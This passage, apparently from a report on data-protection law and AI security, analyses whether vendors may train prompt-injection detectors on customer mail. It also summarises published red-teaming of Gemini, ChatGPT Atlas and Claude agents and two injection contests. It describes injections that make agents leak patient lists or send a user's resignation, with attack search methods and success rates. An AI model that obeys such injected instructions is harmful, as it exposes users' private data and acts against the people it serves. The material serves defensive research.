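Training on personal data can make the model itself personal data. The EDPB treats a model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood, for each person in the training data, that someone could extract their data directly from the model or obtain it through queries. The assessment must consider all the means that the vendor or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the possibility that the model leaks.

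An injection detector returns a score, so unlike a general model, it can't reproduce a patient list from its training data. But someone who already has a copy of an email could submit it and look for an unusually confident score, which would suggest that the email was in the training data. If the vendor built the detector from a language model and the model file leaked, an attacker could examine it more closely.

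Regulators would ask for test results against such attacks. They would also look at how the vendor selected and filtered its data, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can influence the model. The EDPB distinguishes between models that anyone can query and models that only employees can reach. Injection detectors are somewhere in between, since outsiders can't access them directly but can send them emails and see which get through.

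If a regulator finds that a vendor trained a model unlawfully, it can fine the vendor, restrict the processing or order the vendor to erase part of the data. If partial erasure isn't possible, it can order the vendor to erase the whole data set or the model, provided that is proportionate. American regulators have ordered deletions too.

A vendor that retrains its injection detector every few weeks could comply with an erasure order fairly cheaply. Erasing a general model after adversarial training on a few thousand hospital emails would cost far more, though a regulator might accept retraining or another remedy instead. This gives vendors another reason to keep customer data out of their general models.

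If a model was trained unlawfully, the consequences for its later use depend on whether it contains personal data. If it does, the unlawful training can count against its continued use. A hospital that adopts a detector trained on other hospitals' mail should check where the data came from, especially if a regulator or court has already found a breach. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, so the earlier breach shouldn't affect its operation, though the vendor could still face penalties for the training. National law can be stricter. The EDPB's opinion cites an Italian rule that bars organizations from using data processed in violation of data protection law.

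### How long may the vendor keep the email?

Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR allows an organization to keep identifiable personal data only as long as it needs the data for its purpose. The GDPR sets no fixed number of days, and copies of the same customer data kept for different purposes can have different limits.

Keeping a copy in an abuse-monitoring log for 30 days may be reasonable if investigators need that long to connect related requests. Anthropic may keep flagged sessions for two years, which would need a stronger justification, such as an open investigation. When the service ends, Article 28 requires the vendor to delete or return the data it holds for the hospital, whichever the hospital chooses, unless the law requires the vendor to keep a copy.

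An attack can also justify keeping the email longer. The hospital has to document personal data breaches and report each one to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It needs the record of the session to find out which patients the theft affected, so it could tell the vendor to preserve that session while the rest of the month's mail expires.

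This rule is hardest to meet for a training set, because trainers like to keep old attacks to check that new detectors still catch them. The vendor could write variants of the white paragraph that contain no personal data and check that they work in a mock office. It could then delete the original email after weeks instead of years.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening some of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part that amends the GDPR was still not law as of December 2026, and its main AI provision has changed several times.

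The Commission proposed a new Article 88c, which would have recognized legitimate interests as a basis for developing and operating AI. Member states opposed it in April, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. By September they had moved the idea into a recital, and the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) objected that this didn't give businesses enough certainty. On October 21 the member states, in the Council of the EU, agreed on a position that restored the provision as Article 88bis.

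According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), that text lets companies rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when they develop or operate an AI system or model. They still have to weigh those interests against people's rights, and people can still object. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls the change "a digital expropriation of Europeans". Noyb believes that the article would in practice put AI companies' interests ahead of users' rights, and that the safeguards the Council mentions already apply.

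Even on noyb's reading, the new article wouldn't obviously let a vendor train on the hospital's mail. It would give a controller a firmer legal basis, but a processor would still have to follow the controller's instructions, and the contract wouldn't change. The vendor would gain more with consumer accounts, where it generally decides how to use the data.

The Council's exception for sensitive data is narrow, covering health data only when it appears in AI training data incidentally and as a residue, so a company may not collect it on purpose. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if deletion isn't technically possible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A few medical details in a collection of shopping emails might qualify for the exception. A vendor that gathers mail from a hospital's billing office would have trouble calling the health data incidental,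 because it knows the mail will contain some.

White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. But the Council added an article on coded data that resembles the *SRB* judgment. KIberblick reports that coded data wouldn't count as personal for a third party who can't identify the people behind it, while anyone processing data on another's behalf would always remain under the GDPR. A vendor could then benefit when a hospital sends it a coded sample to use independently, but not while running the hospital's agent.

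The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council and the Commission can start only after that. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Parliament's camps were still far apart in early October.

A separate part of the package, which amends the EU's AI Act, has been in force since July. While negotiating it, the Council and the Parliament supported a new legal basis for using personal data to detect and correct bias in AI systems, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Lawmakers could write a similar provision for detecting attacks, with limits on what vendors may keep, but the Council's data proposals, as KIberblick and White describe them, don't include one.

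### Two readings of the present law

A vendor can reasonably argue that security justifies training on attacks in customer traffic. The GDPR requires the vendor to protect the data it handles, Recital 49 recognizes security as a legitimate interest, and regulators give threat detection as an example. Attackers keep changing their methods, so a detector that is never trained on new ones will eventually stop working. On this reading, training is lawful if the vendor removes health data, masks names, limits retention and can show that synthetic attacks aren't enough.

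A hospital's lawyer could argue that the vendor received the email as a processor, so the rules on what a controller may do don't entitle it to train on that email, even for a good reason. Article 28 of the GDPR has no exception for security research. On this reading, the vendor needs the hospital's instruction or written permission before it trains, and the hospital can give permission only if the new use is compatible with the original one.

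| Use of the email | If security training is lawful with safeguards | If the vendor needs the hospital's instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scan it in transit | Yes | Yes, as part of the secure service the hospital ordered |
| Store it | Yes, for as long as the security purpose requires | For the purposes and period the hospital has agreed to |
| Let a person read it | Yes, if automated review isn't enough and the reader sees as little patient data as possible | If the instructions cover it, for example to investigate an alert |
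| Train a detector | Yes, once the health data is out and if manufactured attacks won't do | Only with specific permission, and still without the health data |
| Train a general model | Doubtful, because the model may reproduce text and other methods may work as well | Only with specific permission, which would be harder to justify |

The hospital's reading fits the text of the GDPR better. Security might give a controller a legal basis, but that doesn't show how a processor can appoint itself controller without breaking Article 28. The security argument is much stronger for a personal account, where the vendor is usually a controller from the start. If the clerk had used one, the vendor could argue about necessity and expectations without needing the hospital's instruction, but the patient list would be just as much a problem under Article 9.

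## United States privacy law and court orders

The United States has no general privacy statute like the GDPR. If the hospital is in Sacramento, a vendor that wants to train on the hospital's email has to consider a telephone-era wiretap law, a health-privacy law, the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that break their promises, and courts that can order the vendor to keep its logs or hand them over.

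### Is the vendor an eavesdropper?

Section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a 1967 law, forbids outsiders to read a message in transit without the consent of everyone in the conversation. Courts have applied the act to online communications as well as telephone calls, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2026). People can sue for at least $5,000 per violation without proving a loss, according to Privacy World's *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025). A vendor that unlawfully read one email from each of 100,000 Californians could therefore face a claim for $500 million.

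The hospital isn't eavesdropping when it reads its own mail, because the law exempts the parties to a conversation. Its vendor shares that exemption only if a court treats the vendor as part of the hospital's equipment. Google asked for this treatment in *Ambriz v. Google*. The plaintiffs had phoned companies that used Google's call-center AI service, which transcribed and analyzed calls live and suggested replies to staff. Google compared the service to a tape recorder and said it could train on the calls only with the companies' permission, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025).

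Federal judges in California had been using two tests to decide whether a vendor is an outsider. Under the extension test, from *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a vendor is an outsider only if it uses the data for its own purposes. Under the capability test, from *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), it is an outsider if it could use the data that way, whether or not it does.

On February 10, 2025, Judge Rita Lin chose the capability test and let the case proceed. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains that Lin declined to read a requirement of use into the other clauses of section 631 because one clause already covers using intercepted information. She inferred the capability from Google's terms, which let it use call data for its own purposes with the business's permission. Google argued that its contracts forbade such use without that permission.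 The National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025) reports that the court answered that a contractual ban doesn't remove the ability.

So a promise not to train is an incomplete defense, but the two tests together still give a vendor good reason to make the promise and keep it.

| What the vendor does with customers' messages | Extension test | Capability test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trains a shared model on them | Outsider | Outsider |
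| Doesn't train, but its terms let customers opt in | Part of the customer's equipment | Outsider, as in *Ambriz* |
| Has no means of using them for itself, for example because it stores nothing | Part of the customer's equipment | Arguably part of the customer's equipment |

A vendor that trains on the messages loses under both tests, but one that doesn't has a defense before some judges. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to belong in the middle row, since both let business customers opt in to training. The clause that would let the hospital donate the white paragraph could therefore help a plaintiff argue that the vendor is a third party to every other customer's messages. A ban on training would be safer in court, and ZDR safer still, but both would leave less data for training a detector.

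Two more federal courts in California adopted the capability test later in 2025. In one case, the plaintiff alleged that ConverseNow, whose AI system takes phone orders for Domino's, used callers' data to enhance its own services. The court treated this as a reason to call ConverseNow a third party, according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025). Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, describe a newer suit against SoundHound, whose voice agent answered a call to a Chipotle restaurant. The plaintiff quotes SoundHound's privacy policy, which mentions using conversations to improve its services, as evidence against the company. If a vendor announced "we learn from attacks on each customer to protect all of them," plaintiffs could quote that statement against it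 too.

### Courts that ask for proof of reading

The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from these courts, took a narrower view in *Gutierrez v. Converse* in July 2025. The plaintiff had used the chat window on Converse's website. The judges found no proof that the chat vendor had read her messages or tried to, and said that being able to read them wasn't enough, according to Fisher Phillips' *Federal Appeals Court Hands Out Win in Website Chat Wiretap Case*. In a separate opinion, Judge Jay Bybee argued that the first clause of section 631, on wiretapping, doesn't apply to internet communications, as Mayer Brown (2025) reports.

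*Gutierrez* doesn't rule out the capability test, because it concerned the evidence a plaintiff needs after both sides have exchanged documents, while *Ambriz* concerned what a plaintiff must allege for a case to proceed. One of the two later rulings that adopted the test, *Valencia v. Invoca*, came four months after *Gutierrez*. But a plaintiff whose allegations are sufficient may still lose on the evidence. In October 2025 another federal judge threw out a claim against an eating-disorder clinic because nobody had read the data in transit, and urged the legislature to "speak clearly" about the internet, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Court Grants Summary Judgment for Defendant* (2025).

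A vendor that runs an injection detector can't use Converse's defense, because the detector reads every message it scans. The vendor could instead argue that it read a delivered message rather than one in transit, since the glove email had already reached the hospital's mailbox when the agent fetched it. This argument would be weaker for an agent that listens to live calls.

A security software company also won a related case. Users of Gen Digital's browser security extension sued the company for intercepting their traffic with search engines. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Gen Digital in October 2025 because the plaintiffs hadn't adequately alleged that it was an outsider to those communications, as Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Wiretap Claims Based on Party Exception* (2025) explains. Unlike a supplier or patient who writes to the hospital, though, these plaintiffs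 had installed the software themselves.

The closest suit to one about an agent that reads mail is *Thele v. Google*, which challenges Google's decision to turn on Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default. A federal court dismissed it in July 2026 because the plaintiffs did not identify any personal information that Gemini had accessed or any concrete harm. They have since amended their complaint. A plaintiff would find it easier to identify a harm if an agent had emailed their hospital bill to a thief. Plaintiffs can also file in California state courts, where the rules on who may sue can be looser, as Bleicher and Landis note.

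An early draft of California's Senate Bill 690 exempted certain activities with a "commercial business purpose", which might have covered training a detector. The version the governor signed on September 30, 2026, is much narrower, according to WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026). It ends private suits over websites and apps that record addressing data, such as the source of a visit, but still allows suits over the contents of messages, which an injection detector needs.

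### Federal exceptions for communications providers

The federal Wiretap Act generally requires only one party's consent, so the hospital's agreement would usually be enough. But consent doesn't count if the purpose of the interception is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. A suit against Granola, the maker of an AI notetaker for meetings, includes the argument that violating California's wiretap law is such a wrong.

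The act also has exceptions for communications providers. One lets a provider intercept and use messages where this is a "necessary incident" to providing the service or to protecting the provider's own "rights or property". The second ground suits a vendor looking for customers who abuse its models. It fits injection defense less well, because the glove attack harms the hospital and its patients, not the vendor's property. The vendor would do better to rely on the first ground and argue that a mail agent that obeys strangers is unusable, so defending it against injection is necessary to providing the service.

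Another exception covers a provider acting "in the ordinary course of its business". In January 2026 a federal judge in Illinois applied it to RingCentral, a telephone company whose AI transcribed and analyzed calls to dental clinics. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) explains that the judge considered the analysis essential to the service RingCentral sold. The judge distinguished the case from earlier ones in which companies had used what they intercepted to target advertisements.

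Scanning the glove invoice resembles what RingCentral did. Training a detector for other hospitals falls somewhere between that and advertising. The vendor could argue that a detector can't work without training, but a plaintiff could reply that the vendor could have used synthetic attacks. The vendor would first have to show that it provides a communications service, which is easier for a telephone company than for a company whose model processes other people's mail.

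The federal exceptions don't decide claims under California law. Farley and Saladrigas expect plaintiffs to file more of their suits in states with their own wiretap laws.

### Patient data under HIPAA

HIPAA applies to hospitals and to their "business associates", the companies that handle patient information for them. A vendor whose agent opens the patient list is a business associate, and the hospital must sign an agreement with the vendor that lists what the vendor may do with the data.

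HIPAA protects information about patients, so it doesn't cover the glove invoice or the white paragraph about an audit unless either mentions a patient. The European rule is stricter because it also protects the clerk and any supplier who is a named person. A vendor could train on the invoice without violating HIPAA if it could reliably separate the invoice from the balance list. The rest of a billing office's mailbox would be harder to sort, because many of the messages are about a patient's bill.

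A business associate may use protected information only as its agreement permits or the law requires. Scanning fits easily, since HIPAA's security rule requires the vendor itself to guard against threats it can reasonably anticipate. Training a detector for all customers would need one of these permissions:

1. *Management and administration.* The agreement can let the vendor use patient data for its own "proper management and administration". The rules don't define the phrase. A vendor could call a better detector part of running a secure business, but it looks more like developing a product.
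2. *Data aggregation.* The agreement can let the vendor combine data from several hospitals for analyses that relate to those hospitals' own operations. This would cover a comparison of injection rates at 40 hospitals, and perhaps a detector that only those 40 use. It would hardly cover a detector for law firms and shops.
3. *Patient authorization.* Each patient can agree in writing. For a mailbox with thousands of patients, this is impractical.
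4. *De-identification.* If the agreement allows it, the vendor can strip the data of everything that identifies patients. HIPAA then no longer limits what the vendor does with it.

De-identification is the realistic choice, and HIPAA allows two methods. The vendor can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, email addresses, account numbers and most dates, provided it knows of no way to identify a patient from what remains. Alternatively, a qualified expert can examine the data and document that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Both methods concern patients and people connected with them, so the vendor could keep the attacker's audit address and the fact that the hospital had never written to it before.

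Software that removes names from ordinary prose misses some. If it misses one in 500, a training set that began with 10,000 patient names will still contain 20.

De-identifying data is itself a use of the data, so a vendor may do it only if the agreement permits it, even though doing so protects patients. A hospital that wants a better detector could add a sentence allowing de-identification only for suspected attacks.

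Patients can't sue under HIPAA, which government agencies enforce, but they can sue under state law. Farley and Saladrigas describe two California suits over AI tools that recorded conversations between patients and doctors. The plaintiffs say nobody asked their permission, and that the tools' notes falsely stated that they had agreed. They are suing under the wiretap law and California's medical confidentiality statute.

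### Broken promises and deleted models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. In January 2024 FTC staff published a warning to "model-as-a-service" companies, which sell access to models they host. Such a company may be liable if it promises not to use customer data for secret purposes and then trains on it, "be it directly or through workarounds". The warning covers promises made anywhere, including in advertising, and FTC staff included small businesses and large organizations among the users whose privacy is at stake. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) reports that the agency added a month later that a company can't collect data under one set of commitments and then "unilaterally renege" on them.

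If a vendor promised not to train "models" on business data and then trained an injection detector on it, arguing that a detector isn't really one of its models, the FTC could call that a "workaround". Amending the terms first would help only if customers noticed. The FTC warned against changing a policy secretly or burying the change in fine print, and said companies that want to use data for a new purpose should get express consent.

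The FTC has made companies delete models before. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, told users it wouldn't apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. That was true only for users in some places, and the company used people's photos to develop its own face-recognition technology. In a 2021 settlement, it agreed to delete the models and algorithms it had built from those photos. In 2023 the FTC accused Ring, which sells home-security cameras, of training algorithms on customers' videos without consent, among other failings. Being a security company didn't exempt Ring, which also agreed to delete models.

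The FTC says its past orders covered products developed "in whole or in part" with unlawfully obtained data, so a few such examples may be enough to require deleting a whole detector. Each training example slightly adjusts the same set of numbers inside the model, so no separate part holds what the model learned from one customer. If 200 of a detector's 100,000 training examples came from a hospital that hadn't agreed to their use, the vendor may have to delete the detector and train a new one on the other 99,800. It can do this quickly if it recorded where each example came from. Otherwise, it can't show which examples were lawfully obtained, and it may lose all of them.

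The problem can also spread to later models. Vendors use existing detectors to label new text, so a new detector may learn from labels that the tainted one assigned. The main model may also learn from the tainted detector's labels if its trainers used them to judge whether it had resisted an attack. It is unclear whether an order would cover these later models, but "in part" is a broad phrase. European regulators can also order erasure, so one mistake could lead to orders in both the United States and Europe to delete the same detector.

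A January 2026 ruling suggests that private plaintiffs will have more trouble getting models destroyed. A jury had found that Google invaded the privacy of people whose app activity it kept collecting, in anonymized form, after they switched off a setting. The jury awarded them about $426 million. The plaintiffs also asked the judge to make Google destroy the algorithms and models it had created or modified with the data. The *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) rejected that request. The judge reasoned that the collection wasn't illegal in itself and that the violation came from Google's misleading disclosures, which Google had since corrected. In the judge's view, the damages also already compensated people for Google's use of their data.

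Everalbum and Ring both settled, so their cases don't establish that a judge would have ordered the deletions over their objections. The Google verdict shows that anonymizing data doesn't excuse breaking a promise about collecting it. A vendor that promised in its contract not to train on the hospital's mail could still be liable for doing so, even if it followed HIPAA's de-identification method perfectly.

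### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

A court can also prevent a vendor from deleting data. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for training models on its articles, and wanted to examine ChatGPT's output for copies of them. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, either at a user's request or after the usual 30 days.

The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without ZDR, according to OpenAI's answers as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities. OpenAI said ZDR customers weren't affected because it had never stored their content. A hospital using the API on standard terms would have had its logs kept past the usual 30 days, with no set end date. Willison thought paying API customers might well move to vendors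 whose retention promises a court hadn't overridden.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025, but it still had to keep the logs it had already set aside. By then the parties were disputing how many conversations OpenAI had to hand over. They had settled on a sample of 20 million from tens of billions, with identifying details removed. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. On November 7, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and refused to reconsider in December.

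District Judge Sidney Stein upheld those rulings on January 5, 2026. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that conversations with no copied articles could still matter to OpenAI's fair use defense. Wang had relied on three protections for users: the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order that limits what the parties may do with the logs. OpenAI says it complied. In March, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to block copied text.

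The case didn't involve prompt injection, and the people whose chats became evidence weren't parties to it. A vendor's attack records would be open to courts in the same way, and they could do the vendor more harm. Suppose a vendor keeps 400 sessions that it has labeled as successful injections, including the hospital's. If patients sue over the stolen balance list, their lawyers will ask for all 400. The labels would show what the vendor knew about its agent's weaknesses and when. If the vendor labeled the hospital's session in March but didn't tell the hospital until June, the label would be the best evidence against the vendor.

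American courts also expect a company to preserve relevant records once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, and a vendor that discovers a theft of patient data probably should anticipate one. The vendor would then have to keep the session for years, even if it had planned to delete it after 30 days or had promised the hospital that it would.

A lawyer concerned only with litigation would therefore advise the vendor to scan the mail, block what it can and store nothing. Storing nothing could hurt the vendor even in court, where records could help it by proving, for example, that its agent warned the clerk.

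### What consent can fix

Careful work with clear consent is still possible in some cases, but the laws require consent from different people. The hospital's explicit agreement would satisfy its contract with the vendor, usually satisfy the federal Wiretap Act, and remove the FTC's main complaint. Under HIPAA, the hospital can allow de-identification, but it can't simply hand over identifiable records for the vendor to build a product for everyone.

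In California, where section 631 applies, the supplier and the patients who write to the hospital would also have to agree. A notice at the bottom of the hospital's replies would reach a new sender only after the first message. A supplier could agree when it registers with the hospital. Strangers can't agree in advance, and strangers send many of the attacks. (The attacker is also a party to the conversation, though an unlikely plaintiff.)

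Consent works best for a single attack the customer has already found. None of the laws above seems to stop the hospital from giving the vendor written permission to train on the white paragraph, as long as it mentions no patient. Continuous training on the whole mailbox is much harder to justify by consent, because it would include thousands of ordinary messages from people nobody has asked.

Consent wouldn't stop a court from ordering the vendor to produce the donated sample in a lawsuit. But the sample the other side's lawyers received would contain sixty words about an audit, without a patient list.

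## Defenses trained on attacks made by laboratories and contests

A vendor that writes its own attacks avoids most of these legal problems, because the attacks contain no customer mail. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all trained defenses this way. Contests run by Microsoft and the security company Gray Swan have added hundreds of thousands of attack attempts from people who agreed to share them. If defenses trained on this material can stop the glove invoice, the limits on using customer traffic matter little to vendors.

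### The training loop

Suppose a vendor wants its billing agent to resist emails like the glove invoice. Laboratories vary the details, but the loop runs roughly like this:

1. Generate. A program writes thousands of imaginary office scenes, each with a clerk's request, some earlier conversation, a set of tools and a made-up patient list. An attacking model writes an injection, and the program places it in one of the emails.
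2. Attack. The program runs the agent in each scene and checks whether it did what the attacker wanted, such as mailing the list to a particular address.
3. Keep the successes. Injections that work in many scenes go into the training set. The attacking model also learns from them, so its next attempts improve.
4. Train. The trainer adjusts the agent's model until it ignores the injection and finishes the clerk's task.
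5. Repeat. The attacking model starts again on the new version of the agent, because the old injections no longer show what a determined attacker could do.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, state the attacker's aim mathematically. The attacker wants the injection x with the highest expected success over the private data d and user requests u that occur in real conversations:

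x* = argmaxₓ E[A(x, d, u)]

Here A is 1 if the agent sends out the private data and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody outside those conversations knows how d and u are really distributed, so the attacking program averages over N invented conversations instead:

(1/N) × Σ A(x, dᵢ, uᵢ)

An injection that scores well on the second formula scores well on the first only if the invented conversations resemble real ones.

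The loop has big advantages over customer traffic. The program plants the attack, so it can label the attack text correctly. It can also run the same scene without the injection to get a matching harmless example. The supply of attacks depends only on the computing budget, and Google's researchers spent less than $10 to find a highly successful injection against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The passport numbers and patient lists are made up. A laboratory can also find attacks that criminals haven't used yet and that therefore don't appear in customer traffic.

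### Google's defense of Gemini

Google DeepMind published the most detailed account of such a defense. Its researchers wrote thousands of synthetic conversations in which the user revealed a passport number, a social security number or a password reset token. The user then asked Gemini to summarize an email or a calendar invitation that contained an injection. An attack succeeded if Gemini emailed the secret to the attacker or wrote it into the shared calendar event. The attacker didn't know the secret, and a single injection had to work across many conversations.

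Three programs searched for injections. Actor-Critic used one model to propose injections and another to suggest improvements, based on how likely the target was to comply. Beam Search started with a blunt request and added random fragments of text, keeping those that made compliance more likely. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) rewrote injections in ordinary language and kept the promising ones, using only the target's responses. The researchers then gave successful injections to a language model, which wrote many thousands of variations for the training set.

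Google also needed examples of good behavior. It ran Gemini on the same conversations with an added warning about revealing private information, then used a classifier to keep only responses that stuck to the user's request. It trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes without showing it the right answer.

The training set included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Each program ran a new search against each model, and the table shows the success rate of the best injection it found.

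| Search program | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Training nearly eliminated the attacks that relied on random text. It did much less against attacks in ordinary language, like the glove invoice, and TAP still almost always succeeded with the calendar tool. These tests covered only the model, without the other safeguards in Google's products. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than 2.0, and Shi and colleagues think this made the ordinary-language attacks harder to reduce, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow injected ones better.

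Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust in an easier test. The researchers took 1,799 prompts with injections written for Gemini 2.0, involving five tools absent from the training set. The injections' success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They say that without the fresh attacks they would have overestimated the new model's robustness. A test built from injections in customers' mail would have the same weakness, because criminals wrote those injections for an earlier version of the agent.

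Adding the written warning to the trained model cut TAP's success rate with the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the warning alone, the rate against Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%, so the warning accounted for most of the protection on this unfamiliar tool. But the warning told the model not to expose private information at all, and sharing it is sometimes legitimate, as when a hospital wants to send a balance list to its auditor.

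The training and the tests used the same three search programs. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that training protects against known attacks but that nobody can quantify its protection against unknown ones. Their tests covered only attacks that needed a single extra tool call.

### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. Before committing to an injection, the attacker can try it in a simulator, which runs the browser agent and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can then revise the injection and try again. Access to the agent's reasoning gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outside attackers, who don't see it.

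It found attacks that unfolded over tens or hundreds of steps. In one, a malicious email told the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI also saw strategies that hadn't appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. It trained a new version of the agent against the attacks, prioritizing those that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users.

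OpenAI published no success rates. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections. The Atlas work is good evidence that a laboratory can find new attacks without customers' mail, but it doesn't show how much training on those attacks helped.

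When OpenAI sees real attackers using a technique, it can also imitate the technique in the simulator and train against the imitation. It evidently thinks real attackers may still find techniques that its own attacker hasn't. OpenAI doesn't say whether it looks for real attackers' techniques in business customers' traffic.

### Anthropic's browser agent

In November 2025, Anthropic reported results for the simulated-web training described earlier. It tested its browser agent against an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. Each rate below is the share of all attacks on that model that succeeded.

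| Model | Model alone | With the original safeguards | With the new safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The new safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. They brought the older Sonnet 4 down to 2.0%, well below Opus 4.5 without them. They included better classifiers for spotting injections and better handling of what the agent does after a warning. Anthropic says it trained the main model on simulated web pages, but doesn't say what examples it used to train the classifiers. So these figures can't show that manufactured attacks were enough to develop the safeguards.

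Opus 4.5 did much worse on a test by Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, while an attacker with ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time and one with 100 attempts 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figures would be

1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38% and

1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

The real figure for 100 attempts is far lower, so the weaknesses are probably concentrated in certain situations, while no attack worked in others. If so, a trainer would gain more from finding another weak situation than from writing another thousand attacks for a strong one.

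Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes training probes to scan tool results for injections. Probes are typically small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. If a probe finds a likely attack, Claude receives a warning and can check with the user. Anthropic introduced the probes with Opus 4.5 and has since widened the range of attacks they cover.

Scores have continued to improve. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside injection benchmark from Gray Swan. The 2.0% success rate mentioned earlier for attacks on Opus 5 was down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, but these were designed rather than randomly sampled from real attacks. Even in a random sample of that size, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at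 95% confidence.

The documents that accompany new models may not show where the training attacks came from. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November 2026 system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, found no meaningful differences between the card's summary of how Anthropic trained the model and the summaries in earlier cards.

### Two contests

Contests also supply attacks written by people. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that Microsoft hosted in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Entrants wrote an email to a fictional person who used an AI assistant. The email had to be among those the assistant retrieved, get past any detector, and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. At the hardest level, the message had to include a profit forecast from another email in the inbox.

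The contest rules gave Microsoft an irrevocable license to use the entries for almost any purpose, including in a public data set. None of the standard business contracts described earlier gives a vendor rights nearly as broad.

Gray Swan's contest, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Its organizers designed the scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies.

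| | LLMail-Inject | Gray Swan's contest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 839 | 464 |
| Attempts | 461,640, with 208,095 different texts | About 272,000 |
| Setting | One email assistant, running on either of two models, with various defenses | 13 models in 41 scenarios: 18 with office and consumer tools, 15 with code, 8 with graphical interfaces |
| Success | Under 1% of first-phase entries passed every stage | From 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
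| Who gets the attacks | Everyone | Partner companies get attacks on their own models and on openly downloadable ones; the UK and US government institutes get everything; the public gets 95 |

LLMail-Inject shows how much a detector constrains an attacker, because emails blunt enough to work were often detected. In the first phase, about 19% of detected emails made the assistant call its email tool, compared with 4% of undetected ones.

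For the second phase, the organizers strengthened the defenses and blocked close paraphrases of earlier entries, and the entrants adapted. One version of Microsoft's text classifier caught 60% of the first-phase emails that triggered the tool, but only 42% of the second-phase ones. No second-phase entrant beat the stronger of the two models when all the defenses ran together.

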